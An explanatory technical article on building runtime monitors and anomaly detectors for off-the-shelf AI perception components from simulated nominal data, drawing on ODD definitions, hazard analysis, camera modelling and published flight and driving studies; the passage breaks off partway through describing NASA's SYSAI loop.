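# Building anomaly detectors for off-the-shelf AI components from simulated nominal behaviour

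## Off-the-shelf AI components and the missing training data

An off-the-shelf AI component is a trained AI model that an organisation buys or licenses as a finished product and builds into a larger system. It might transcribe speech, find people in camera images or predict when a pump needs maintenance. The supplier is the company that trains and sells the component, and the integrator is the company that builds it into a system and is responsible for that system's safety.

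An integrator usually receives a description of the interface, some performance claims, and the means to run the component. The supplier keeps the training data and often the architecture, the learned weights, and the values computed inside the network. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes this as common for firms that assemble autonomous vehicles and aircraft from parts developed by other companies. Suppliers have reason to be guarded, since a good model concentrates knowledge that an outsider could reverse-engineer, according to the *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, which writes engineering standards for European space projects. The handbook therefore recommends as much care over access to the model as over access to the raw data.

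Missing training data is a bigger problem than missing documentation would be for ordinary software. Engineers can write down what a conventional program should do for each input and test it against that description, but nobody can do this for a task like finding the people in an image. The supplier instead collects examples, which determine what the component does. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK's nuclear regulator, therefore treats the training data as the component's real specification. An integrator without the data has no full account of what the component learned to do. The supplier's performance figures fill only part of the gap, because a figure measured on one mix of inputs may not hold on another.

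A hypothetical company that builds driverless tow tractors for freight yards buys a pedestrian detector. The detector accepts a camera frame and returns a box around each person it finds, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The supplier claims in its data sheet that the detector finds 98 per cent of pedestrians within 40 metres. The company doesn't know whether the supplier trained it on images of city streets, warehouses or something else, and can't tell whether any of those images showed a person in a reflective jacket crouching behind a trailer.

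### What a monitor does

Testing alone can't settle such doubts. There are too many possible images to test them all, and a learned component's output can change abruptly between similar inputs, so it may fail on an image that lies between two it handles correctly. Integrators therefore add a monitor, a separate part of the system that watches the component during operation and triggers a fallback when something looks wrong. The fallback is a safe action or a simpler system that takes over. For the tow tractor, it could be braking to a halt.

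A monitor can rarely check whether an output is correct. Adelard points out that if a conventional program could work out the right answer for every input, the integrator would install that program instead of the AI. Monitors therefore check for warning signs, and Adelard classifies monitors by where they check for them.

Environment monitors check that the operating conditions and the component's inputs stay within a known safe range, and they don't need access to the component's internals. The yard company could fit a light meter and a rain sensor, or analyse the camera frames before they reach the pedestrian detector. The main difficulty is checking the system's stated operating conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). A phrase such as "adequate lighting" is easy to write but hard to verify from an image. Adelard's suggestions include narrowing the ODD to conditions that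 a monitor can measure, or changing the surroundings, for example by adding lamps.

Health monitors check the component's internal state for signs of uncertainty or strain, so a buyer who can't see inside the component can't use most of them. Two weaker versions are still possible. The monitor can read a confidence score if the interface returns one. It can also run the component several times on slightly altered copies of the same input and check whether the output stays stable, which takes extra computing time but doesn't require access to the internals. Adelard warns against treating any such number as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. The evidence also isn't independent, because it comes from the component being monitored.

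Behaviour monitors compare the component's outputs with fixed limits or with rules that should always hold, so they also work on a sealed product. In an example from ECSS, a learned component on a spacecraft estimates the distance to a rendezvous target from images, while a Kalman filter, a classical algorithm that combines measurements with a model of motion, calculates the bounds within which the distance should lie. An estimate outside those bounds raises an alarm, and the spacecraft can then fall back on its other sensors or steer away. This check does not need the image component's training data, because the laws of motion supply the reference. Few tasks have such a convenient reference. No equation gives the positions of pedestrians in a freight yard, although a monitor could still flag a person who vanishes from one frame to the next.

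### Why detectors start from training data

Where physics and simple rules run out, integrators turn to an anomaly detector. This is the part of a monitor that scores how far an observation departs from nominal behaviour, meaning the inputs the component should expect and the outputs it should give when the system works as intended. One of the simplest detectors keeps a reference set R of recorded observations and scores a new observation x by its distance d to the nearest record:

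s(x) = min d(x, r), taken over all r in R

The monitor raises an alarm when this anomaly score exceeds a threshold. An alarm during nominal behaviour is a false alarm, and a failure to raise one during abnormal behaviour is a missed detection. More elaborate detectors replace the stored records with a model, which must still be fitted to some reference set.

Most published methods use the component's own training data as the reference set, because a learned component tends to cope with inputs like those it learned from and its behaviour on other inputs is hard to predict. An input unlike those drawn from the reference distribution is called out-of-distribution, and its distance from the training data is a rough measure of how far the component is operating outside what it was trained on. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, explains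 novelty detection as a comparison between a new object and the kinds of object the system trained on. Adelard likewise concludes that any monitor for out-of-distribution inputs necessarily depends on the training data. Some methods also need access to the network's internals, because they record the range of values inside the network while it processes the training set and later flag values outside that range. A buyer with neither the training data nor access to the internals cannot use any of these methods as published.

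The obvious remedy is to build the reference set from something else, but that changes what the score measures. Three distributions are in play:

- The **training distribution** is what the supplier's training data came from. The integrator can't see it.
- The **operating distribution** is what the component meets in service. The integrator sees it only after deployment, or in part through trials.
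- The **simulated distribution** is what the integrator generates. The integrator controls it completely.

For an off-the-shelf component, engineers have little basis for the common assumption that training and operating data come from the same distribution. The distribution of the simulated data may differ from both. The difference between simulated data and real operating data is called the simulation gap.

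Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the operational design domain (ODD), which is part of the real world, from the region the model has learned, which overlaps most of the ODD. Their example is a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside the ODD but possibly outside the learned region. The learned region can also have holes in the middle, where the training process failed to pick up a sign despite having the data. An integrator who simulates the ODD can mark its outer boundary but can't tell from the simulations where the learned region ends, because that depends on the supplier's data and training process.

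An anomaly detector trained on simulated inputs measures how far an input is from the simulation, which doesn't directly show how far it is from the supplier's training data. Suppose the freight yard company trains an anomaly detector on thousands of rendered scenes with workers standing, walking and crouching, but the supplier's training data contained no crouching people. When a real worker crouches in front of the tractor, the image resembles the simulated ones, so the anomaly score stays low and the monitor raises no alarm, even though the pedestrian detector was never trained on that posture. The reverse error is also possible. If the company forgot to simulate snow but the supplier had plenty of snowy images, the monitor will raise alarms on the first snowy morning about scenes that the component handles well.

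The company can still learn something indirectly by running the component on simulated scenes. Because the simulator places every worker, the company knows the right answer for each frame and can check whether the component misses crouching workers. If it does, the company has found a weakness before deployment without seeing the training images. This finding covers only the scenes the company simulated, and it applies to the real yard only as far as the rendered images resemble real ones.

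### The proposed substitute and its origins

To replace the missing training data, the integrator defines the conditions in which the component should operate, simulates inputs from those conditions, and either runs the component on them or models what it should return. The resulting inputs and outputs form the simulated nominal set. The integrator trains an anomaly detector on part of that set, uses another part to choose an alarm threshold, and installs the detector as a monitor, with a fallback for when it raises an alarm. The procedure doesn't require the supplier's training data or access to the component's internals.

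No publication appears to have proposed this whole procedure, and no published study appears to have carried it out on a bought component, though its parts have been described separately. Learning a model of normal behaviour and flagging departures from it is an old idea in fault detection. ECSS describes it as a use of unsupervised learning, provided the data represent normal behaviour in all its variations. The National Academies report recommends a separate novelty detector for each learned component. It proposes that designers list the ways in which the environment can vary, such as the size, colour and speed of other vehicles, and then collect or generate data that cover those variations. This advice assumes that the team also has the component's training data to serve as examples of the familiar. Even with that data, the report finds, nobody can check before deployment whether the chosen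 variations are the ones that will matter.

Sharifi and colleagues come closest to the buyer's situation. They assume the integrator has neither the learned component's training data nor access to its internals, and they build their monitor from simulations of the complete system with the component running inside it. In one of their two cases, an aircraft taxis along a runway while a neural network estimates from camera images how far it has drifted from the centreline. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the line. They score this requirement as the actual drift minus the permitted drift, so an aircraft 3 metres off the line scores −2 and one 6 metres off scores +1. A score of zero or above counts as a violation. The monitor uses recent scores, the network's recent outputs and conditions such as cloud cover and the angle of the sun to forecast a range of likely scores for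 the next few moments. It then uses the pessimistic end of that range to decide whether to warn.

The authors judge the approach effective in both cases, the second of which was lane keeping by a self-driving car. The result supports an important part of the proposal, that a useful monitor can be built from simulation and observed outputs alone, but it doesn't validate the rest. Both test systems were established research case studies, not products bought from a supplier, and the monitor forecasts a named safety quantity, whereas an anomaly detector scores unfamiliarity. A forecaster needs someone to state the requirement in advance and a way to measure it, which in the runway case meant comparing satellite positions. An anomaly detector can react to problems nobody named, but it can't tell harmful oddities from harmless ones. In an example from Sharifi and colleagues, a car mistakes a horse-drawn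 carriage for a truck, an error that endangers no one if the car keeps its distance.

### What space and aviation guidance expects

Guidance for safety-critical industries affects whether the proposal's learned monitor is acceptable at all and what the integrator must show about training data.

The ECSS handbook lists the many published models available for reuse in space projects as an opportunity, whether a team takes them whole or retrains them in part, but says new inputs must still come from the same distribution as the training data. For system-level verification, it proposes treating the machine-learning part as a black box, and it notes that engineers can analyse failure modes without knowing how the model works inside. This advice suits an integrator with a sealed product, but the handbook also recommends a "distribution check" that compares incoming data with data the model has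 seen before. An integrator without the training data would need the supplier to provide that check, or would have to substitute simulated data and accept that the check no longer compares inputs with what the model has seen.

The handbook is much less supportive of the anomaly detector itself. It advises surrounding a learned component with a "safety cage" of rules, classical algorithms and hardware limits, and says, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML." The worry is that a second statistical model adds its own failure modes and is harder to qualify than conventional software. Adelard shares much of that caution but allows that some AI components may behave in ways so complex that only another AI system, perhaps a simpler or more explainable one, can monitor them effectively. An integrator can reconcile the two positions by using simple rules first, wherever they exist, and keeping the learned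 detector for what the rules can't express. The yard company would then use the light meter to stop the tractor in the dark and the detector to judge strange-looking scenes in good light. An integrator on a European space project would still have to justify the second model against the handbook's advice.

Aviation guidance places more emphasis on the data. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the EU's aviation safety regulator, EASA, covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one. One problem it aims to address is how to manage the data sets used to train and verify a learned component so that they are correct, complete and representative. The paper is a first set of objectives and not yet definitive guidance, but it shows applicants early what the regulator may expect when they seek approval.

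A buyer can meet only half of that expectation alone. It can assemble verification data, including simulated data, and argue that they represent the intended operation, but it can't argue this about training data it has never seen. A monitor built from simulations doesn't supply the missing evidence, because it was never compared with the training data. That evidence has to come from the supplier, through documentation, an audit or a contract that grants access. A buyer that expects to seek approval should ask for it before buying the component, when the supplier has more reason to provide it.

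## Defining nominal behaviour and the failures to catch

An integrator has to decide what counts as normal before simulating anything, because the detector will accept whatever resembles the simulated nominal set. It is sensible to start with the harm the whole system could do, which safety engineers have established methods for analysing. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from the losses to avoid and look for control actions that could lead to them. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, write that teams rarely adopt these methods for products with machine learning, because the work is slow and depends on experienced specialists. Their position paper proposes that a language model draft parts of a modified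 STPA while people oversee the critical steps.

A landing pad is a simpler invented example than the freight yard. An air-taxi operator buys a person detector to check that a pad is clear before landing. A camera pointing straight down supplies 10 frames a second, so the detector processes 100 frames during a 10-second approach from 50 metres to 20 metres. The aircraft then either lands or breaks off. As in the freight yard, the detector returns boxes with confidence scores, and the buyer can't see its training data or internals.

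### From hazards to signals

The operator can define nominal behaviour in four steps:

1. List the system hazards that the component can cause.
2. Work out which component failures could lead to each hazard.
3. Choose signals that the monitor can observe and that could reveal each failure.
4. Write down the nominal range of each signal and the relations that normally hold between signals.

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) considered the hazards of almost the same task in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. They explain that missing a person is immediately dangerous because the aircraft lands with someone on the pad. A false detection only prevents the landing, and is safe as long as the aircraft can hover, try again or go elsewhere. It becomes dangerous when those options run out, and an attacker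 might cause this by provoking false detections at several sites at once.

Some errors, such as drawing two boxes around one person, cause no hazard, because the pad isn't clear either way. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies this distinction to self-driving cars, where a monitor should ideally step in only for hazardous errors, because every needless intervention makes the component less available. The operator should also check whether each hazard needs a monitor. Adelard notes that a safety argument can instead rely on the rest of the system tolerating the failure, or on the AI preventing greater risks than it creates.

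An operator can list a component's possible failures from its outputs, even if nobody outside the supplier can inspect the network. Adelard suggests that when those outputs are limited in scope, an integrator can be somewhat confident of having listed all the ways they can be wrong, though predicting when they will be wrong remains hard. A person detector can miss someone, report someone who isn't there, put a box in the wrong place or respond too late. The table follows three of these failures through the four steps.

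| System hazard | Component failure | Observable signals | Nominal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft lands on a person | The detector misses someone | Image sharpness and brightness; boxes that vanish between frames | Sharpness and brightness stay within set limits; each box reappears in the next frame within half a metre on the ground |
| The aircraft diverts until its battery runs low | The detector reports someone who isn't there | Box size at the current height | The box fits a human body |
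| The aircraft acts on an outdated image | The output arrives late | Delay between frame and output | Less than 0.1 seconds |

None of the signals for a missed person can confirm a consistent miss, which is a serious gap. If the detector misses someone in all 100 frames, it returns no boxes, which is also the correct output for an empty pad. Vanishing boxes help only when the detector finds the person in some frames and loses them in others. For a consistent miss, the monitor has to rely on the input. It can detect that a frame is blurred or dark, which makes a miss more likely, but it can't determine whether someone is there.

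Some failures show up only in the relation between two signals. For a camera pointing straight down, an object w metres across appears p pixels wide, where

p = f × w / h

Here h is the height in metres and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000, and the operator allows for widths from 0.4 metres, for someone standing, to 2 metres, for someone lying down. A box should then measure 20 to 100 pixels at a height of 20 metres, and 8 to 40 pixels at 50 metres. A 90-pixel box is plausible at 20 metres, but at 50 metres it would mean a person 4.5 metres long. A monitor that checked size and height separately would accept both cases. Under the aviation regulator EASA's definition of the ODD, which Torens and colleagues quote, the permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another.

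### Three operating regions

The operator also has to establish that the conditions it calls nominal are ones in which the component works and the aircraft is safe. Adelard separates three regions for this purpose:

- The **operational envelope** contains the conditions that the integrator expects in normal service. It follows from the application and its requirements.
- The **safe region** contains the conditions in which the system remains safe. The integrator derives it from the safety requirements and the hazard analysis.
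- The **effective region** contains the conditions in which the component is known to work well. The supplier defines it through specifications and tests.

The operational envelope O should lie inside both the safe region S and the effective region E, so that O ⊆ S ∩ E. The ODD describes this envelope in writing, and the integrator uses it to simulate nominal data.

Suppose the supplier's data sheet covers heights only up to 40 metres. The first 10 metres of the descent, about a third of the frames, would then lie outside the effective region. The aircraft might still be safe there, because it has plenty of height to break off the descent, but nobody would have shown that the component finds people from that height. As with the crouching workers in the freight yard, adding simulated scenes from 45 metres to the nominal set would only teach the anomaly detector to accept them. The operator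 could start the check at 40 metres, ask the supplier to test the component at greater heights, or run those tests itself.

The envelope can also extend beyond the safe region. If the hazard analysis finds that the aircraft needs at least 25 metres of height to break off the approach safely, a warning in the last 5 metres comes too late, however accurate the detector is, so the operator would have to make the landing decision earlier.

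The integrator may not know where the boundaries are. Adelard warns of difficulties when the envelope is incompletely defined, or when nobody can establish that the effective region covers it. A buyer is likely to face the second difficulty, since a data sheet might give limits for height and lighting but not for the surface of the pad.

If conditions drift outside the envelope but stay within the safe and effective regions, the system may recover without help, so Adelard reserves intervention for cases where safety or effectiveness is compromised. The operator can therefore get an early warning before the fallback takes over. A narrower envelope allows an earlier warning and is easier to monitor, but it excludes more of the landings that the operator bought the detector to support.

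### The DLR flight tests

Torens and colleagues tested this kind of restriction in October 2022 at a test centre near Cochstedt, Germany. They used a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people on the ground. The drone carried a downward-facing camera and a small neural network for detecting people in the images.

The team set narrower limits for the network than for the aircraft. The aircraft could fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second, with the camera tilted by up to 45 degrees. The network's ODD covered heights from 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and tilts up to 10 degrees. These limits were chosen because a person covers fewer pixels from higher up, speed can blur the image, and tilt changes a person's outline. A geofence, a virtual boundary checked against the aircraft's position, kept the aircraft over the airfield, where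 the background was plain and contained no streets, cars or houses.

Most of the monitoring relied on flight sensors rather than images. The monitor compared the sensors' readings of position, speed and tilt with fixed limits. Satellite positioning gives altitude relative to a mathematical model of the Earth's shape, so the monitor subtracted the terrain height, taken from a map, to get height above the ground.

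A separate monitor calculated four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, the proportion of pixels on edges, and entropy, which served as a measure of contrast. Entropy is

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is the proportion of pixels with grey value i. A low-contrast image uses few grey values and so has low entropy. A software switch treated the network's boxes as trustworthy only when neither monitor reported a problem.

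Many of the drone's twelve flights stayed at 40 metres and 5 metres per second. Others deliberately broke the limits by flying at 10 or 80 metres or at 15 metres per second, or by tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The team recorded 6,993 images and labelled a random sample of 587, which contained 684 objects to find.

| Labelled images | Precision (proportion of detections that were correct) | Recall (proportion of objects found) |
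|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

For the last flight, the engineers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. The edge measure was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the comparison images, so a simple threshold would have separated them. A milder blur might be harder to detect.

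The tests suggest that a few easily measured conditions can identify many of the images on which a detector does badly. However, the size of the improvement depends on how many flights broke the limits, and the network still missed about one object in eight within the ODD. A monitor that checks only the flight conditions wouldn't flag those misses. The DLR team also trained its own network and chose the ODD limits partly from the training data, whereas an operator who buys a detector would have to rely on the supplier's stated limits and the operator's own tests. The monitor wasn't connected to the autopilot, so the flights didn't show whether its warnings would have led to safer landings.

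### Limits on conditions and limits on images

Conditions such as height and speed don't translate neatly into properties of an image. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD combined a cone of approach positions and camera angles with requirements such as clear daylight and good weather. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 synthetic training images in an existing set fell inside the cone. The image records contained no information about weather or lighting, so the ODD monitor checked only the cone.

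They tested the ODD monitor alongside a version of DLR's image-property monitor and a third monitor that read values inside the network. Without any monitor, the network made an error on about 20 per cent of 2,212 test images. The table gives percentages of all the test images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% |
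| Network internals | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught about half the errors, but they also rejected nearly a third of all images even though the network had handled them correctly. The paper considers this loss of availability too high for safety-critical use. A buyer would probably do worse, because the image-property monitor used the training data and the third monitor needed access to the network's internals.

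In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues added artificial faults to the images. With the mildest level of random noise, the image-property monitor rejected almost every image, although the network was still right on 68 per cent of them. The sharpness limit for the landing pad should therefore be set at the point where the detector starts missing people. The operator can look for this point by running the detector on simulated scenes with known answers. A limit based on the sharpest images available would stop many safe landings.

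### What practitioners struggle to specify

Engineers in industry report trouble defining such limits. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with ten people with experience of machine learning in critical systems, mostly at companies in fields such as driving and telecommunications. Five had difficulty defining metrics and limits for a monitor. Confidence scores were available, but it was unclear how they related to correct behaviour. A functional safety manager said, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?" An integrator who starts with hazards can answer that question before anyone chooses a score.

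Four interviewees described the model as a black box, so they couldn't trace how an internal fault leads to a failure. One blamed a supplier that wouldn't share the details. Heyn and colleagues recommend avoiding such restrictive protection of intellectual property. Interviewees also raised problems that a buyer can't solve by negotiating with the supplier. A car's computer has little capacity to spare for monitoring, and a second check rejects some correct detections. One interviewee objected to shifting all responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor. Ten interviews can't establish how common these problems are, but they show that experienced companies have them.

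Vague descriptions of operating conditions also caused trouble. One interviewee's team had a requirement to collect data in varying weather and didn't know what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, gives an example of a requirement precise enough to monitor. Engineers set a minimum brightness for the training images, and the monitor raises an alarm when the average brightness of the incoming images falls below that value.

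The air-taxi operator can use a shared specification in the same way, for both its simulations and its monitor. It divides the ODD into five factors and gives each a few levels:

| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres | 4 |
| Surface | Concrete, asphalt, grass and painted metal | 4 |
| People on the pad | None, one, two, and three or more | 4 |
| Sun angle above the horizon | 15, 40 and 65 degrees | 3 |
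| Image blur | None, slight and moderate | 3 |

This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 576 combinations from which to sample simulated scenes. The nominal set includes scenes with people on the pad because the object detector is meant to find them. A person on the pad is a reason not to land, but a correct box around that person shouldn't trigger an anomaly alarm. The table omits rain, snow and darkness because the operator doesn't intend to land in them. The operator still needs separate sensors for these conditions, because the anomaly detector won't necessarily flag a condition that was left out of the simulations.

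## Simulating nominal inputs and obtaining the outputs

The air-taxi operator can sample from 576 combinations of height, surface, people on the pad, sun angle and blur. For each one, it needs images that could have come from the aircraft's own camera, with the corresponding bounding boxes and confidence scores. Errors in either carry through to the anomaly detector, because these data are its only record of normal behaviour.

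### Choosing a simulator and modelling the camera

Much of the research on simulators concerns self-driving cars. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) maps 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests. It describes how a simulator that is less demanding than reality can hide failures and give engineers false confidence, and how unrealistic features in a simulator can lead them to investigate failures that never happen on the road.

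An anomaly detector learns from the simulated frames how much variation to accept. If those frames are cleaner than real ones, it learns too narrow a range and raises alarms at ordinary camera noise. If they vary more than real frames, the range is too wide and the detector accepts some faults as normal.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues report that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system, and that repeated runs in a single simulator can also differ. The operator should record the simulator's version and random seed for every run, and repeat a few scenes unchanged to see how much the results vary.

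A buyer can model the camera well even if it knows little about the component, because it owns the camera. In a typical digital camera, the noise in a pixel grows with brightness:

variance = aμ + σ²

Here μ is the pixel's average value, a is a constant that depends on the camera, and σ² is the variance of the noise present even in darkness. The operator can photograph an evenly lit grey card at several exposures and plot the variance against the average. The line's slope is a and its intercept is σ². If a is 0.05 and σ is 2, a pixel with an average value of 100 has a standard deviation of √(5 + 4) = 3, and the operator should add that much noise to the rendered pixel. Compression and automatic sharpening change the noise, so the rendered frames should go through the same processing as real ones.

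Motion blur follows from the camera's geometry. If the aircraft drifts sideways at v metres per second while the shutter is open for t seconds, the image smears by

b = f × v × t / h

pixels, where f and h are the focal length and height, as in the formula for box size. With f = 1,000, a drift of 2 metres per second and an exposure of 0.01 seconds, the smear is 1 pixel at 20 metres and 0.4 pixels at 50 metres. A 3-pixel smear at 50 metres would take a drift of 15 metres per second, which is unlikely just before landing. If the operator wants that much blur at that height, it should simulate poor focus or vibration instead.

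The operator can render only part of the image. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a model car around obstacles on indoor tracks and repeated the runs in a simulated copy. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives while a program inserts virtual objects into its sensor data. Of the two driving systems they tested, one steered directly from camera images, and the other used a depth sensor to find obstacles and planned a path around them. The table gives the number of failed runs.

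| Driving system and track | Real | Simulated | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The full simulation produced too many failures in some cases and too few in others. When the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs in the room and in the simulation, so its real failures came from perception, not steering. Mixed reality matched the real failure count in each case, although three to eight runs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

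The air-taxi operator could apply the idea by filming empty pads from a drone and adding rendered people to the footage. The surface, light and camera noise would be real. The operator would have to match each person's shadow to the sun, and it could only use conditions it had filmed.

### Which scenes to simulate

The operator can sample scenes in proportion to how often it expects to meet them, or spread its runs evenly over all the combinations. Suppose 2 per cent of landings are on painted metal, and 1 per cent of approaches find three or more people on the pad. If the two are unrelated, 11,520 runs sampled by expected frequency would include about two with a crowd on painted metal, while an even spread would include 720. Two runs are too few to learn from, so a detector trained on the frequency-based sample might raise an alarm at the next crowded metal pad, even though the component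 is supposed to handle it.

Even coverage has its own drawback. Crowded metal pads would make up about 6 per cent of the simulated runs but only 0.02 per cent of landings, so a false-alarm rate measured on those runs would be a poor guide to the rate in service. The operator can correct for this by giving each run a weight

w = p / q

where p is the share of real landings under those conditions and q is their share of the simulated runs. Painted metal would get a weight of 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08. A sensible compromise is to train on the even spread and apply the weights when estimating alarm rates, though they are only as good as the operator's forecast of where and when it will land.

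Combinations that can't happen should be left out, because including them would only widen the range the detector accepts. In London, for example, the sun never rises above about 62 degrees, so an operator that flew only there would drop the 65-degree level.

Covering every combination takes many more cases as the number of factors grows. A smaller plan includes every pair of levels from different factors, such as grass with low sun, at least once. It needs at least 16 cases, because height and surface alone form 4 × 4 pairs and each case contains only one of them. Covering every triple takes at least 64 cases, because height, surface and number of people form 4 × 4 × 4 triples. Standard tables called orthogonal arrays reach both minimums for these five factors.

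A nominal set needs more than the 16 or 64 cases that may be enough for a first look at a component's weaknesses, because it also needs variety within each combination. The operator therefore simulates all 576 combinations 20 times, changing the people's clothing, postures and positions each time. In each run the aircraft stays near the chosen height for 100 frames. This gives 11,520 runs and 1,152,000 frames, which would take 32 hours to simulate in real time. The operator should add some complete descents from 50 to 20 metres to give the detector examples of boxes growing as the aircraft approaches.

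A million frames are much weaker evidence than the number suggests. Frames taken a tenth of a second apart show the same people on the same surface in the same light, and if the component misses someone in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent frames as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of frames, m is the number per run and ρ is the correlation between frames from the same run. If ρ is 0.9, the 1,152,000 frames are worth about 12,800 independent ones, only slightly more than the number of runs.

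The operator should therefore keep each run whole when splitting the data into training and calibration sets. Otherwise the calibration set will contain near-copies of training frames, and the detector will appear to recognise normal scenes better than it does. Separate runs can also resemble each other. If the simulator contains only 12 human figures, thousands of extra runs won't show how the component responds to a figure outside that set.

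In *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*, Esen and Liao (2023) also derived scenes from an ODD, for a car that parks itself. Their ODD included parking bays at least 5 metres long and 2.3 metres wide, and car speeds from −1 to 2.8 metres per second. In their main scenario, one pedestrian hides another, who then steps into the car's path. They used search software to look for the versions most likely to end in failure. This tests a system efficiently, but the air-taxi operator shouldn't build its nominal set this way, because the search favours unusually difficult scenes.

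### Two ways to obtain the outputs

Once the operator has the frames, it can run the bought person detector on them and record its outputs. Or it can write a program that generates the outputs a detector should return if it meets its specification.

Recording the real component's outputs captures behaviour that is unlikely to be in a data sheet. For example, its bounding boxes may usually be 10 per cent too wide, and its confidence may drop from 0.9 to 0.6 when someone is lying down. The anomaly detector will learn to accept both. The method needs nothing from the supplier except a component that can be run. However, the recordings also include the component's mistakes. If it regularly misses people who are crouching, the anomaly detector will learn that a frame with a crouching person and no box is normal.

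Outputs generated from the specification don't have this problem. The simulator supplies the position of every person, so the program can draw a correct box around each one. But the program also has to produce confidence scores, slight errors in the boxes and changes from frame to frame, and the specification probably doesn't describe these. For example, we can't tell from a claimed detection rate of 98 per cent which people the component misses or what scores it gives the rest.

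The programmer has to guess how the component behaves, and the generated outputs may differ from the real ones. If every generated box fits perfectly, the monitor will raise alarms at the real component's slightly loose boxes. If the programmer allows too much variation, the monitor will accept outputs that the real component would produce only when something was wrong.

For the air-taxi operator, recordings of the real component are a better basis for a learned detector than the specification. The specification is more useful for setting fixed limits, such as the maximum delay or the range of possible box sizes at each height, where any violation matters, however often it occurs.

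### Filtering out mistaken outputs

The operator can check the recordings against the simulator's known positions and remove wrong outputs, but must first define "wrong". A common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the component's box and the true box divided by the total area the two cover. Engineers often count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

That rule can discard harmless outputs. Suppose a person occupies a box of 40 by 40 pixels, and the component returns a 60 by 60 box that contains all of it. The IoU is 1,600 / 3,600 = 0.44, so the output fails, although a slightly oversized box doesn't endanger anyone on a landing pad. For their parking system, Esen and Liao used a safety measure based partly on intersection over ground truth, which divides the shared area by the area of the true box alone. This ratio would be 1 for the same output. The operator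 could use it to check that boxes cover people, and limit box size separately.

If the component makes a mistake in 4 per cent of frames, filtering out those frames loses about 46,000 of them and leaves gaps in the sequences, which is awkward for a monitor that checks whether boxes vanish. Removing every run that contains a mistake avoids the gaps but could lose far more data. If mistakes occurred at random, only 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent, of the 100-frame runs would remain. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the loss would be smaller, but the operator may still prefer to tolerate brief errors that the rest of the system can handle.

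The filter also removes more frames from some conditions than from others. If the component performs poorly in low sun on painted metal, the filter will remove many of those frames and keep the easier ones. The anomaly detector may then flag the whole condition as abnormal. The resulting alarms could be useful if the component is unreliable there, but they will also stop landings on which it would have worked. The operator should count the frames removed from each of the 576 combinations before accepting the result, because a combination that loses most of its frames may not belong in the ODD.

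Filtering out recordings in which the component missed someone helps only if the detector receives the image, or some measurement of it, as well as the output. An empty result is correct for an empty pad, so a detector that receives only outputs will learn to accept empty results even when the component has missed someone.

The simulator's labels also need checking, because they include people the component can't be expected to detect, such as someone completely hidden under an awning. The operator should set a minimum visible area, and should keep the rejected outputs as examples of component errors for testing the monitor.

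### NASA's route from simulations to runtime checks

A group led from NASA has used simulations of a system with a learned component to write checks for a monitor. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) and *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) study a task much like the runway example from Sharifi and colleagues. Here the network estimates how many degrees the aircraft is off course as well as its distance from the centreline, and a simple controller uses both to steer. The researchers ran the system in the X-Plane flight simulator.

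Their analysis software, SYSAI, works in a loop:

1. It chooses the conditions for a run, such as the aircraft's starting position and heading.
2. The simulated aircraft taxis down the runway, and SYSAI records the result, such as its greatest distance from the centreline.
3. SYSAI updates a statistical model that divides the possible conditions into regions and fits a simple model within each.
4. It uses the model to choose the next run, concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

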